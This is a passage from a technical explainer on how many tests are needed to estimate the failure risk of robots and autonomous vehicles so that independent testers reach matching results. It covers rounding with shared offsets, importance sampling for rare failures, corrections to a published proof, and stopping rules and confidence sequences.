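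If each product gets its own offset, though, two robots with the same true risk could get reports almost 0.09 apart, and a riskier robot could be reported as less risky than a safer one. With a common offset, rounding can turn a small difference into a tie but can't reverse the order of two estimates. For published rankings, the regulator could collect all the entries for a season and then draw one offset for the whole group.

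### When the offset is unlucky

The promised 10% is an average over all possible offsets, but testers must use the boundaries set by the one that was drawn and published. An offset of 0.0074, for example, puts a boundary at 0.10. If a robot's true risk is 0.10, about half of its testers will then report 0.054 and the rest will report 0.146. Both reports are within the tolerance, but under a legal limit of 0.10 the robot would pass with the first and fail with the second.

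Impagliazzo and colleagues call a random string "good" if one particular output is very likely under it. At ρ = 0.1, their general result on good strings is weak, guaranteeing only, for example, that under at least 80% of random strings, one output appears at least half the time. The rounding procedure gives a stronger guarantee. For any given system, at least 92% of offsets keep every boundary more than τ′ away from the true risk, and with those offsets two testers agree at least 98% of the time. With the remaining 8%, agreement can fall to about one half. Reducing that 8% to 1% would take about 10.8 million tests per tester.

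Testers could still disagree if they were allowed to redraw the offset whenever an estimate came out close to a boundary. They would need a rule for what counts as close, and for some systems, two testers would get estimates on either side of that limit, so one would redraw and the other would not. A standard can instead specify in advance what happens when two testers report neighbouring cells, for example that the higher report counts.

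## What exact agreement costs in tests

In the example with τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, accuracy alone required 1,060 tests. Guaranteeing matching reports in 90% of pairs, by rounding with a shared offset, required 193,124. This number grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the largest share of pairs allowed to disagree, so halving ρ requires roughly four times as many tests. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no other method can avoid this growth, because any programme that estimates every risk to within τ and disagrees with a repeat run at most a share ρ of the time needs at least a constant times 1/(τ²ρ²) tests.

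### Why no method avoids it

The proof converts each risk estimate into a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose a tester passes a system if its reported risk is below 1/2 and fails it otherwise. If the reports are within τ of the true risk, a system with a true risk of 1/2 − τ nearly always passes and one with 1/2 + τ nearly always fails. Between these two risks, either verdict is acceptable. Matching reports always give matching verdicts, so repeatable estimates need at least as many tests as repeatable verdicts.

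Now fix the shared random numbers, such as one particular offset. The verdict then depends only on the test results, and the chance of passing depends only on the true risk r:

A(r) = Σ aₖ · P(k failures in n tests), summed over k from 0 to n,

where aₖ is the share of records with k failures that lead to a pass. Each probability in the sum is a polynomial in r, so A(r) has no jumps. For nearly all choices of the shared random numbers, it is close to 1 at the lower end of the band and close to 0 at the upper end, so it must equal one half somewhere in between. Two testers who examine a system with exactly that risk disagree half the time. Different random numbers move this crossing point but can't remove it.

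The curve can't fall steeply enough at a crossing to make the crossing nearly harmless, because n tests barely distinguish two risks that are much less than 1/√n apart. Differentiating A(r) shows that its slope near r = 1/2 is at most about √n in magnitude, so the curve falls from 2/3 to 1/3 over a range of risks at least about 1/(3√n) wide. Throughout that range, two testers disagree with probability 2A(1 − A), which is at least 4/9.

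The band is 2τ wide, so a risk drawn at random from it lands in the stretch with probability at least 1/(6τ√n). The random draw is necessary because the stretch lies in a different place for each choice of shared random numbers, and no single system's risk falls in it for every choice. A programme that meets its guarantee for every system also meets it on average over a random system. So ρ must be at least a constant divided by τ√n, and solving for n gives the bound.

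Counting disagreement along the whole curve, not just its middle third, gives n ≥ 1/(36τ²ρ²), apart from a small correction for δ. This bound establishes how fast the required number of tests grows as τ and ρ shrink. For τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, however, it is only about 1,100 tests, far below 193,124.

Much of this gap arises because the rounding formula is cautious. If the estimates are approximated by a bell curve instead, about 6,800 tests and cells 0.069 wide are enough for the same τ, δ and ρ. Accuracy alone takes about 660 tests under the same approximation, so exact agreement requires roughly ten times as many tests, rather than 182 times as many. The approximation is good for samples this large, though it is not a proof. The number of tests still grows with 1/ρ², and reducing ρ to 0.01 raises it from 6,800 to about 350,000.

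### What 10,000 tests can promise

If the budget is fixed, testers can turn the rounding formula around and ask what tolerance it allows. With τ′ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), the answer is

τ = τ′ · (1 + ρ − 2δ) / (ρ − 2δ).

For 10,000 tests and δ = 0.01, τ′ is 0.016, which is the tolerance for a single tester who doesn't need to match anyone.

| Allowed disagreement ρ | Tolerance from the rounding formula | Tolerance from the bell-curve approximation |
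|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The formula's tolerance of 0.56 is useless, because always reporting 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The cells would have to be 1.09 wide, wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. For ρ = 0.02 or less, the formula gives no tolerance, because it requires ρ to exceed 2δ.

The simplified formula given by Capito and colleagues and in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) would raise the four tolerances to 0.07, 0.18, 0.41 and 1.09. By that formula, 10,000 tests can't support a useful report at ρ = 0.1, although the bell-curve figures suggest they can, with a tolerance of about four percentage points.

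### Verdicts near a pass limit

A certificate needs only a verdict, so the testers can share a random pass limit instead of a whole set of rounding cells. Suppose a regulator wants robots with a risk of falling of 0.08 or less to pass, and those with a risk of 0.12 or more to fail, each with 99% probability. With a fixed limit of 0.10, about 1,400 tests are enough, but two testers disagree half the time on a robot whose true risk is 0.10. If the regulator draws the limit at random between 0.086 and 0.114 and gives it to all testers, about 17,000 tests bring disagreement down to 10% or less for every robot. (Both figures use the bell-curve approximation.)

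More elaborate designs can't improve on comparing a score with a random threshold. Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers*, prove that any repeatable pass-or-fail test can be rewritten in this form. The score for a set of results is the probability that the original test would pass it, taken over all choices of the shared random numbers, and the threshold is a shared random number between 0 and 1. Two testers with scores of 0.70 and 0.75 then disagree only if the threshold falls between their scores, which happens 5% of the time. The original test must have disagreed on those two sets of results at least as often, because it passed one of them five percentage points more often than the other. The rewritten test is just as accurate and needs no extra tests.

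Aamand and colleagues also separate the number of tests needed for agreement from the number needed for confidence. Earlier methods multiplied the 1/ρ² term by log(1/δ), so a smaller error probability δ increased what was already the largest part of the total. For a band of width ε, their method needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² + 1/(ε²ρ²) tests, so a smaller δ adds only about as many tests as it would with an ordinary method.

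*Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar separation for estimates by adding a check. The tester first makes a repeatable estimate with a modest error probability, then makes an ordinary estimate from fresh tests. If the two are close, the tester reports the repeatable one; otherwise, the tester reports the ordinary one. Only the ordinary estimate has to meet the strict δ. The repeatable estimate has to be more accurate than the final tolerance requires, so that a good one passes the check even when the ordinary estimate is slightly off.

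### Stopping as soon as the verdict is clear

When failures are rare, the cost also depends on how high the band lies. Write p₀ for the highest risk that must pass and q₀ for the lowest risk that must fail. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*, prove that the worst-case number of tests is, up to constants and logarithms,

q₀ / ((q₀ − p₀)²ρ²).

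The numerator contains q₀ because rare events have smaller variance, so fewer tests can separate two risks a given distance apart. The earlier upper bound had 1 in place of q₀.

For p₀ = 0.0001, q₀ = 0.0002 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0002/(10⁻⁸ × 0.01), or 2 million tests, while the earlier upper bound gives 10 billion. If testers may stop early, the formula for the average number of tests has ρ in place of ρ², which gives 200,000.

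The testers again share a random limit between p₀ and q₀. Each tester works in rounds, and each round has about four times as many tests as the one before, which halves the margin of error. The tester stops once the estimate is more than two margins of error from the limit, and passes the system if the estimate is below the limit or fails it if the estimate is above. The true risk is then almost certainly on the same side of the limit as the estimate, so two testers should give the same verdict even if they stop after different rounds.

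Early stopping saves so much because most random limits are far from the true risk. It takes a number of tests proportional to 1/d² to settle a limit at distance d. If the true risk is 0.00015, half of all possible limits are at least 0.000025 away. Only one in ten is within 0.000005, where the verdict takes at least 25 times as many tests. With ε for the width of the band, averaging 1/x² over distances from ρε to ε gives

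(1/ε) ∫ dx/x² = (1/ε²)(1/ρ − 1).

For ρ = 0.1, the average is 9/ε², against 100/ε² for a limit at the smallest distance.

No rule can reduce the average much further. Suppose a programme needed m tests on average. A tester could stop it after m/ρ tests and finish with an ordinary, unrepeatable test. The programme would reach this cut-off at most a fraction ρ of the time, so its verdicts would still be nearly as repeatable. Its worst case would now be about m/ρ tests. That number must be at least of order 1/ρ², so m must be at least of order 1/ρ.

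A tester who must commit to a budget in advance gains less from this, because the cap on tests is still of order 1/ρ² and reliability as defined here depends on that cap. All testers also share the same limit, so if it happens to fall close to the system's true risk, every one of them needs many tests. A test house that runs many programmes and pays only for the tests it uses does save money.

The constants matter here too. On the bell-curve approximation, a fixed-size procedure for this example needs about 4.7 million tests rather than 2 million. Hopkins and colleagues' published algorithm has much larger constants, chosen to simplify the proof. With δ = 0.01, its first round alone takes about 28 million tests, so a test house would have to work out smaller round sizes before using it.

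A dishonest party who picks the limit from inside the band can change the verdict only for systems with risks between p₀ and q₀, because every limit in the band gives a test that handles risks below p₀ and above q₀ correctly. Hopkins and colleagues make the same point about scientists who might choose their random numbers to get a significant result.

### When many risks must all match

A robot's safety report might list ten risks, such as falling, hitting a person or dropping a load. If two testers' figures for each risk match 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten match only 35% of the time. For the whole report to match 90% of the time, the chance of disagreement on each of the N risks must fall from ρ to ρ/N. Because the number of tests grows as 1/ρ², each risk then needs N² times as many tests, or 100 times as many for ten risks.

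The total number of tests depends on whether one test can cover every risk. If one push test shows whether the robot fell, whether it hit someone and whether it dropped its load, a programme for N risks needs N² times as many tests as a programme for one risk. If each risk needs its own tests, the factor is N³, or 1,000 for ten risks.

Rounding all the risks together divides both factors by N. The ten estimates form one point in a ten-dimensional space. Rounding each estimate separately cuts this space into boxes, and two testers disagree when a wall lies between their points. Rounder cells have less wall area for their size than boxes, so they separate fewer pairs of points. Hopkins and colleagues prove that finding a good repeatable estimate is essentially the same problem as filling space with cells that have little wall area. With the best cells, the number of tests that score every risk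 grows with N, and the number of separate measurements grows with N².

The best cells known so far are hard to use because the time needed to compute which cell a point falls in grows exponentially with N. If testers can measure each risk separately, early stopping is an easier way to get the same N² growth. Each risk has an allowance of ρ/N and takes on the order of N/ρ measurements on average, so all N risks take on the order of N²/ρ. This works even if the risks are correlated.

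Banihashem and colleagues extend the result from risks to almost any set of statistical problems. If k problems each take n tests, a programme can answer all of them repeatably with about nk tests. Treating them separately takes nk², because each problem has its own chance of producing a mismatch and these chances add up. The joint method makes the mismatches tend to occur in the same pairs of runs, so most pairs have none.

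Treating the questions jointly requires knowing all of them at the start. In many test programmes, the result of one stage decides what the next one examines. A tester then has to commit to each answer before seeing the next question, and can't coordinate the mismatches. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, this setting requires on the order of nk² tests. A regulator who wants matching reports therefore has a reason to publish the full list of questions before testing begins.

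Accepting the shortest possible list of reports instead of a single report removes the factor 1/ρ² from the number of measurements needed, but that number still grows with N². Chen and colleagues prove that this growth remains, apart from a logarithmic factor, even if testers decide during the programme how many measurements to make.

### Cheaper kinds of agreement

For a single risk, the largest saving comes from settling for approximate repeatability, which accurate estimates already provide. If η is the largest acceptable gap between two estimates, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a gap of η or more has a probability of at most ρ if each tester runs

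n ≥ ln(2/ρ) / η²

tests. For η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1,199 tests. Reducing ρ to 0.01 raises the number to 2,120, and reducing it to 0.001 raises it to 3,041. The cost now grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, while exact agreement takes about 50 times as many tests when ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Testers also don't need to share any random numbers.

For a report with many categories, testers can allow a few verdicts to differ. Hopkins and colleagues (2024) show that allowing up to about R of the N verdicts to differ reduces the average number of measurements by a factor of R. Each category can then have a disagreement probability of about R/N, and because the categories use independent random limits, the number of mismatches rarely rises far above its average. The number of measurements also grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ.

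Sometimes a regulator only wants to know which categories are riskiest. The same paper gives a method that returns at least K categories whose risks are close to the highest, and the number of tests it needs grows as N^(4/3)·K^(2/3). The table compares these options for 100 categories, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of ρ.

| What two testers must agree on, for 100 categories | Measurements needed, relative to one category |
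|---|---|
| All verdicts, with a fixed number of tests for each category separately | 1,000,000 |
| All verdicts, with joint rounding or early stopping | 10,000 |
| All but about 5 verdicts | 2,000 |
| A set of at least 10 categories close to the worst | 2,150 |
| A set of at least 1 category close to the worst | 460 |

Some programmes report a rule instead of a number, such as "the robot falls if the push exceeds this force". If the force can take any value on a continuous scale, exact agreement on the cut-off is impossible in general, however many tests are run. *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, by Hopkins and colleagues, studies three weaker requirements for such rules.

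One form of agreement requires two testers' rules to give the same prediction for most of the conditions that occur in use. For a cut-off, the number of tests needed is then of order 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²), where γ is the share of conditions on which the rules may differ and α is how far a rule's error rate may exceed the best possible. With γ = 0.02, ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the two terms are 2,500 and 40,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

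Another requirement is that the rules agree on any single condition chosen in advance, such as a push of 50 newtons from the left, except with probability ρ. A tester can achieve this by repeating an ordinary learning procedure about 1/ρ² times on fresh data and combining the results.

The remaining option still requires identical rules but lets the testers share a list of conditions without outcomes. Each tester runs separate tests to find out when the robot falls. The shared list makes exact agreement possible for every kind of rule that can be learned, but the number of tests grows with the square of the rule's complexity instead of in proportion to it. All three options require shared random numbers, which agreement within a tolerance on a single risk does not.

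## Rare failures and importance sampling

If a system fails once in a thousand runs, 1,000 tests drawn from the nominal distribution p will produce about one failure. Importance sampling produces more failures from the same number of tests. The tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they arise in use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

### Reweighting the failures

Suppose hard pushes from the front make up 1% of the pushes a robot will meet in use. The robot falls in 10% of these and never falls from other pushes, so its true risk is 0.001 per push. The tester chooses an *importance distribution* q in which half of the pushes are hard frontal ones. Out of 1,000 tests, about 500 are hard frontal pushes, and about 50 of those end in a fall. Since q produces these pushes 50 times as often as they occur in use, each fall counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimated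 risk is (50 × 1/50) / 1,000, or 0.001.

The factor 0.02 is the *weight* w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of a hard push, and the general formula is

r̂ = (ψ(x₁)w(x₁) + … + ψ(xₙ)w(xₙ)) / n, with each x drawn from q.

The estimates average to r* over many repetitions, provided q gives every failing condition some chance of appearing. In the example, their standard deviation is about 0.00014. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 53,000 tests to match that.

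In principle, a single test could be enough. If q drew only failing conditions, in the same proportions as p, every weight would equal r*, and so would every estimate. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing r*, as Gao and Karniadakis (2025) point out in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*. Practical methods search for a q close to this distribution.

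### How many tests a given q requires

A badly chosen q can require far more tests than p. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(p‖q) = E[ln(p(x)/q(x))], with x drawn from p.

D is the average logarithm of the weight over the conditions that arise in use. It is zero if q equals p, and it grows as q gives less probability to conditions that are common under p. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that importance sampling needs about e^D tests, as long as the logarithms of the weights stay fairly close to their average. This is because e^D is a typical weight. If q draws a typical condition 1,000 times less often than p does, about 1,000 tests from q will include that condition as often, on average, as one test from p.

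Applied to a failure rate, their theorem states that n = e^(D+c) tests give an average error of

E|r̂ − r*| ≤ √r* · [e^(−c/4) + 2√P(ln w(x) > D + c/2)], with x drawn from p.

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the tester adds tests. The second covers conditions with unusually large weights.

For rare failures, the error has to be small relative to r*, and e^D tests may be far too few for that. In the example, e^D is about 2, and a fall will rarely occur in two tests. For rare failures, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace p in the divergence with the distribution of conditions *given that the system fails*. The exponential of this new divergence is 20 for the q in the example and 1,000 for plain sampling. The number of tests needed is some multiple of these values, but their ratio of 50 is close to the saving calculated above.

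### A budget calculated before testing

Capito and colleagues combine this theorem with rounding. Their main proposal, Algorithm 3, takes as inputs p, q, the tolerance τ, the allowed disagreement ρ and r̄, the highest true risk of any system in the class.

1. Set the cell width α = 2τ/(1 + ρ) and the tighter tolerance τ′ = ρτ/(1 + ρ), and draw the shared random offset.
2. Starting from c = 0, raise c in small steps until r̄ · [e^(−c/4) + 2√P(ln w(x) > D + c/2)] is at most τ′.
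3. Run n = e^(D+c) tests drawn from q and calculate the weighted estimate.
4. Report the midpoint of the cell that contains it.

The values of α and τ′ come from the earlier rounding procedure with δ set to zero. The first two steps use only p, q and the stated requirements, so the testers know n before they run any tests, and n is the same for every system in the class. If a regulator caps the number of tests, c can be at most the logarithm of the cap, minus D. If the search gives a larger c, the testers have to find a better q or accept a looser tolerance.

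Repeatability follows from the average error. If each estimate misses the true risk by at most τ′ on average, two estimates differ by at most 2τ′ on average. As in the earlier rounding proof, the chance that the reports differ is at most this gap divided by α, or 2τ′/α, which equals ρ.

### Errors in the proof

The theorem has √r* in front of the brackets, and the highest value this can take in the class is √r̄. Capito and colleagues write r̄, which is smaller, so their search for c stops too early. When the e^(−c/4) term dominates, their search ends at e^c = (r̄/τ′)⁴ instead of (√r̄/τ′)⁴, so the correct number of tests is 1/r̄² times theirs. For a pendulum test with r̄ = 0.3, τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, the correction multiplies the paper's 145,800 tests by about 11, to 1.6 million.

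In both versions, n grows as the fourth power of 1/τ′, so halving τ′ takes 16 times as many tests, compared with four times as many for plain Monte Carlo. The fourth power comes from the theorem, which Chatterjee and Diaconis designed to find the right order of magnitude; they write that they did not attempt optimal error bounds. Calculating with the variance instead makes n grow as the square of 1/τ′. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) cites a variance-based bound for a closely related estimator, in which the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n.

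A further problem concerns accuracy. An average error of at most τ doesn't ensure that a single estimate is within τ with high probability, so Capito and colleagues add Hoeffding's inequality and get an error probability of 2·exp(−2nτ²). For the pendulum, that is 2·exp(−2916). But Hoeffding's inequality in this form requires every term in the average to lie between 0 and 1, and a failure with a weight of 50 contributes 50. The formula also uses τ where it needs τ′, because rounding takes up the rest of the tolerance. If W is the largest weight that a failure can have (and at least 1), the correct bound is

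2·exp(−2nτ′²/W²).

With 145,800 tests, the exponent is −238/W². The error probability is below 1% if W is at most 6.7, but at W = 20 the bound exceeds one and is uninformative.

### What survives the corrections

The repeatability argument holds for any estimate whose average error is at most τ′, no matter how testers establish that limit. If no weight exceeds W, the variance of the estimate is at most W·r̄/n, so W·r̄/τ′² tests are enough for repeatability. With W = 2 and the pendulum settings, that is 735 tests. Accuracy with δ = 0.01 takes about 13,000 tests by the corrected Hoeffding bound. Testers can therefore still set the number of tests in advance for a class of systems and get both repeatability and accuracy, with far fewer tests than the paper gives.

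However, the saving over plain Monte Carlo disappears. With the same settings, about 3,250 tests drawn from p meet both requirements. Even by the paper's own formula, setting q equal to p would require only about 12,155 tests, a twelfth of the number used. Capito and colleagues report that Algorithm 3 generally needs fewer tests than rounding a plain estimate, but their comparison may depend on the claimed error probability. Their formula for the plain method would require about 3.6 million tests to match an error probability of 2·exp(−2916), but only 7,338 for δ = 0.01.

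No choice of q can fix this, because the guarantee has to cover every system with a true risk of up to r̄. Drawing some conditions more often means drawing others less often, and a system in the class may fail only in those others. The variance of one weighted outcome is E[ψ(x)w(x)] − r*², with x drawn from p. For any q, the average weight over conditions drawn from p is at least 1, so the average over the conditions with the largest weights is also at least 1. If a system fails in only those conditions, its estimate is at least as variable as it would be under plain sampling. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed only if the testers can narrow the class using information about where its systems fail.

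### When every run misses the same failures

Suppose the robot in the first example also falls in 30% of hard pushes from the side, which make up another 1% of pushes in use. Its true risk is now 0.004. The tester doesn't know about this weakness and has chosen a q that produces hard side pushes only once in 100,000 tests. About 99.7% of runs with 1,000 tests will include no fall from the side, and all of these runs will give an estimate near 0.001, a quarter of the true risk.

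The estimates still average 0.004, because about three runs in a thousand include such a fall. The fall has a weight of 1,000, so it adds 1 to that run's estimate and brings it to about 1.001. A tester who got this result would probably suspect a software fault. The other testers' estimates are identical after rounding, and each tester finds little variation among the outcomes of their own tests.

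The divergence between falls in use and q suggests about 17,000 tests here, but 95% of runs of that length would still miss the side falls. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. Take a failure as it would occur in use, and divide its weight by the true risk. For the estimate to settle on the true risk, n has to become large compared with this ratio for almost all failures. For the side falls, which are three quarters of all falls, the ratio is 250,000. The divergence hides this because it averages logarithms, and the frontal falls pull the average down. (Chatterjee and Diaconis allow for it in the second term of their bound.)

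*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an underestimate can look convincing. In its example, the condition is one number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails at both extremes, but the tester centres q on only one of them. If failure starts at 3 and −3, the true risk is 0.0027, and nearly every run reports about half of that. With 10,000 tests, the estimates vary by only about 2%, and seeing one failure at the other extreme would take around a billion tests.

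Engineers' methods for finding q can easily lead to this situation. The *cross-entropy method* fits a distribution to the most dangerous runs found so far, draws new runs from it and repeats. If the first dangerous runs are all of one type, the later ones tend to be as well. Arief and colleagues tried it on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions. Fitting a single bell curve gave about half the true probability, while the estimated relative error mostly stayed below 5%. Fitting two bell curves corrected the underestimate, but a tester has to know or guess that two are needed.

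*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar result for a commercial self-driving truck system. In simulation, two search methods found failures where plain Monte Carlo found none. One of them, adaptive stress testing, needed very few runs but tended to find failures that all followed a single pattern. Those failures are still useful to an engineer looking for faults, but a q built from them could badly underestimate the risk.

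Importance sampling is difficult for language models because they generate text one token at a time, and the weight of a reply is the product of the weights of its tokens. If each token's weight is 1.1, a reply of 100 tokens has a weight of about 14,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a model produces a rare output for a fixed prompt. They draw replies from a copy of the model trained to produce that output more often, and limit the training when the weights become too uneven. For one family of outputs with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with the training included. With 128 replies per estimate, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 was still a factor of about 16 on average. They could measure this error only because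 they had chosen outputs whose probabilities they could establish independently.

Missing a type of failure does little harm if that type contributes little to the risk. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a q aimed only at the most likely type of failure gives accurate estimates with a moderate number of tests. The tester still has to know which type that is, and Bai and colleagues warn of underestimates.

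### Guarding against missed failures

When p and q are written down, large weights can be identified before the first test. In the example, hard side pushes have a weight of 1,000 whether or not the robot falls in them. Algorithm 3 uses this information when it searches for c, which is an advantage over judging an estimate by its test results alone.

A simple precaution against large weights is to draw some of the tests from p. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* that if a share s of the tests comes from p and the rest from a distribution aimed at failures, no weight can exceed 1/s. Drawing half the tests from p, for example, limits the weights to 2. They also derive an upper limit on the risk that holds for any fixed number of tests n and is tighter when the weighted outcomes vary little. In a simulation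 of adaptive cruise control, the gap between this limit and the true risk shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling.

This protection requires many more tests when failures are very rare. In the robot example, half the tests now come from p, so a side fall occurs in about 0.15% of tests, and it takes 2,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Plain sampling would need 1,000. If nobody suspects a type of failure, the mixture is no better at finding it than the half of its tests drawn from p. At 95% confidence, the limit derived by Dietrich and colleagues also includes a fixed allowance of about 17/n when s = 1/2, whereas the entire limit from plain sampling with no failures is 3/n.

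Arief and colleagues get around this with a method called Deep-PrAE. They assume that if a system fails under some condition, it also fails under any condition at least as extreme in every respect. So if a robot withstands a push of 50 newtons lasting 0.4 seconds, it also withstands any push that is both weaker and shorter. Each test without a failure therefore rules out failure across a whole block of conditions, and the method treats everything outside those blocks as a possible failure.

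The tester then estimates the probability of the uncleared region under p. The region contains all the true failures, so its probability is an upper bound on the risk. The estimate needs no further runs of the system because the region is known, and a computer search can find every part of it that q has to cover. The search would be slow with thousands of separate blocks, so the tester uses a neural network to fit a smoother boundary that never cuts into the uncleared region. In a simulation of one car following another, this reduced the number of points for q to cover from 5,644 to 42. Arief and colleagues put the time to check a crash probability of one in a hundred million at about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

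If early testing misses a type of failure, the bound becomes too high instead of too low. In a random-walk problem, for example, it was up to 2.5 times the true probability. This depends on the assumption, however. Plots of simulated crashes support it for the car-following example, but Capito and colleagues report no such simple relation for legged robots, because a larger push doesn't necessarily make them more likely to fall. For such robots, the upper bound is unproven.

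The method also makes it harder for two testers to agree. If they clear different blocks in the first stage, they estimate the probabilities of different regions in the second, and more second-stage sampling won't bring their bounds together. They can round their bounds with a shared offset, but their reports will match reliably only if the first stage is large enough to make the regions nearly equal. They would also have to report the top of the rounding cell, because the midpoint may lie below the true risk.

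## Stopping the tests when the estimate looks settled

Testers who use importance sampling rarely calculate a budget in advance, because the variance of the weighted outcomes depends on the system. According to Capito and colleagues, they commonly measure it as they go and stop once the estimate looks precise enough. The usual yardstick is the *relative half-width*, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate:

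relative half-width = z·s / (r̂·√n).

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcomes so far, including their weights, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The tester recalculates the formula after every test and stops when the result falls below a threshold.

Under plain Monte Carlo, the rule amounts to counting failures. The relative half-width after K rare failures is about 1.96/√K, as in the RAND calculation for road deaths. A threshold of 0.3 requires K to be at least (1.96/0.3)² ≈ 42.7, so the tester stops at the 43rd failure. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used a threshold of 0.2 at 80% confidence, which requires about the same number of failures.

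The rule is attractive because the tester doesn't have to guess the failure rate beforehand. A precision of 30% means the same thing whether the system fails once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

### Why nobody can promise a budget

A system with a true risk of 0.01 takes 4,300 tests on average to produce 43 failures. At a risk of one in a million, it takes 43 million, and testing a system that never fails would continue indefinitely. The number of tests also varies by chance between runs on the same system. At a true risk of 0.01, 95% of runs stop after about 3,100 to 5,700 tests.

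With importance sampling, the number of tests needed also depends on how well q suits the system. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) tested two simulated vehicles with a threshold of 0.3. In ordinary traffic, the first vehicle needed 43.9 million tests and the second, which crashed a third as often, needed 141 million. When the surrounding cars made dangerous moves more often, the first vehicle needed more tests than the second (87,400 compared with 23,200). Averages over ten runs at various settings of q ranged from 114,000 to 185,000 for the first vehicle and from 2,270 to 9,400 for the second. When Capito and colleagues reran this simulator, the largest number of tests was nearly 90,000 for one driving algorithm and about 4,000 for another.

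Very efficient methods have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a method that reached a threshold of 0.2 after 121 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 18 over 100 repetitions. Of those tests, 100 were used to prepare q. If every repetition used 100 tests for preparation, the evaluation averaged 21 tests, still with a standard deviation of 18.

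A tester can put a cap on the number of tests, but a run that reaches the cap hasn't reached the promised precision.

### What repeated checking does to the confidence level

An ordinary 95% interval misses the true risk in 5% of runs if the tester fixes the number of tests beforehand. If the tester recalculates the interval at ten evenly spaced points during the run, at least one of the ten intervals misses in about 19% of runs. If the tester keeps checking indefinitely, an interval is certain to miss eventually.

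Being able to choose when to stop testing helps a manufacturer. Suppose a product's true risk is exactly at the legal limit, and the product passes if the whole 95% interval for its risk lies below that limit. If the manufacturer checks the interval once, the product passes about 2.5% of the time, but if the manufacturer can check up to ten times and stop at the first favourable result, it passes about 10% of the time.

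The relative half-width rule is less exposed, because it depends on the width of the interval and not on which side of a limit it falls. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) proves that, when stopping is based on width, the actual confidence level approaches the intended one as the target width goes to zero. For plain Monte Carlo with rare failures, the interval at the 43rd failure already contains the true risk about 95% of the time, though the estimate is about 2% too high on average because runs with early failures stop sooner. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found this kind of interval reliable from about 30 failures in simulations of a one-in-a-million event, although nothing guarantees it.

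*Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations* (2013) warns that rules based on width can stop much too early if the variance measured in the first tests is too small. If the first test is a failure, the estimate is 1 and both s and the relative half-width are zero, so the rule ends the programme after one test. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, describe the general problem as a mean that is too large compared with the variance.

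A rule based on the *absolute* half-width fails in the opposite case, when the first tests produce no failures. At a true risk of 0.01, 74% of runs have no failure in the first 30 tests, which gives an estimate of zero and an interval of zero width. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) reports a similar problem with a rule that stops when the estimated rate is close enough to an extreme value. In most of the rare-event simulations, that rule stopped near its minimum of 30 samples.

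Requiring a minimum number of failures prevents both accidents under plain sampling, but it doesn't help much when failures have very unequal weights. In the importance sampling example, the robot had a risk of 0.001 from frontal pushes and 0.003 from side pushes. If q instead produced hard side pushes in 0.2% of tests, each fall from the side would have a weight of 5, against 0.02 for a frontal fall. A run with only frontal falls would reach a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 820 tests and 41 falls, with an estimate near 0.001 and an interval from about 0.0007 to 0.0013.

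About 60% of runs stop this way, with a "95%" interval that excludes the true risk of 0.004. A fixed programme of 40,000 tests would include about 24 side falls and give a reasonable interval. The stopping rule causes the error because it ends the runs that haven't yet included a side fall, the type of fall that matters most.

### Intervals that remain valid at every check

The repair is to use intervals that are all correct at once. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … with

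P(r* lies in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The tester may then check the results after every test and stop for any reason, because the interval at the stopping point is one of the intervals in the series.

A simple way to build one is to divide the error probability among the checks, giving the t-th check δ/(t(t + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, however long testing continues. With Hoeffding's inequality applied at each check, reaching a tolerance of 0.05 with δ = 0.01 takes about 4,420 tests, compared with 1,060 for a single check. The intervals are also as wide for a system that hardly ever fails as for one that fails half the time.

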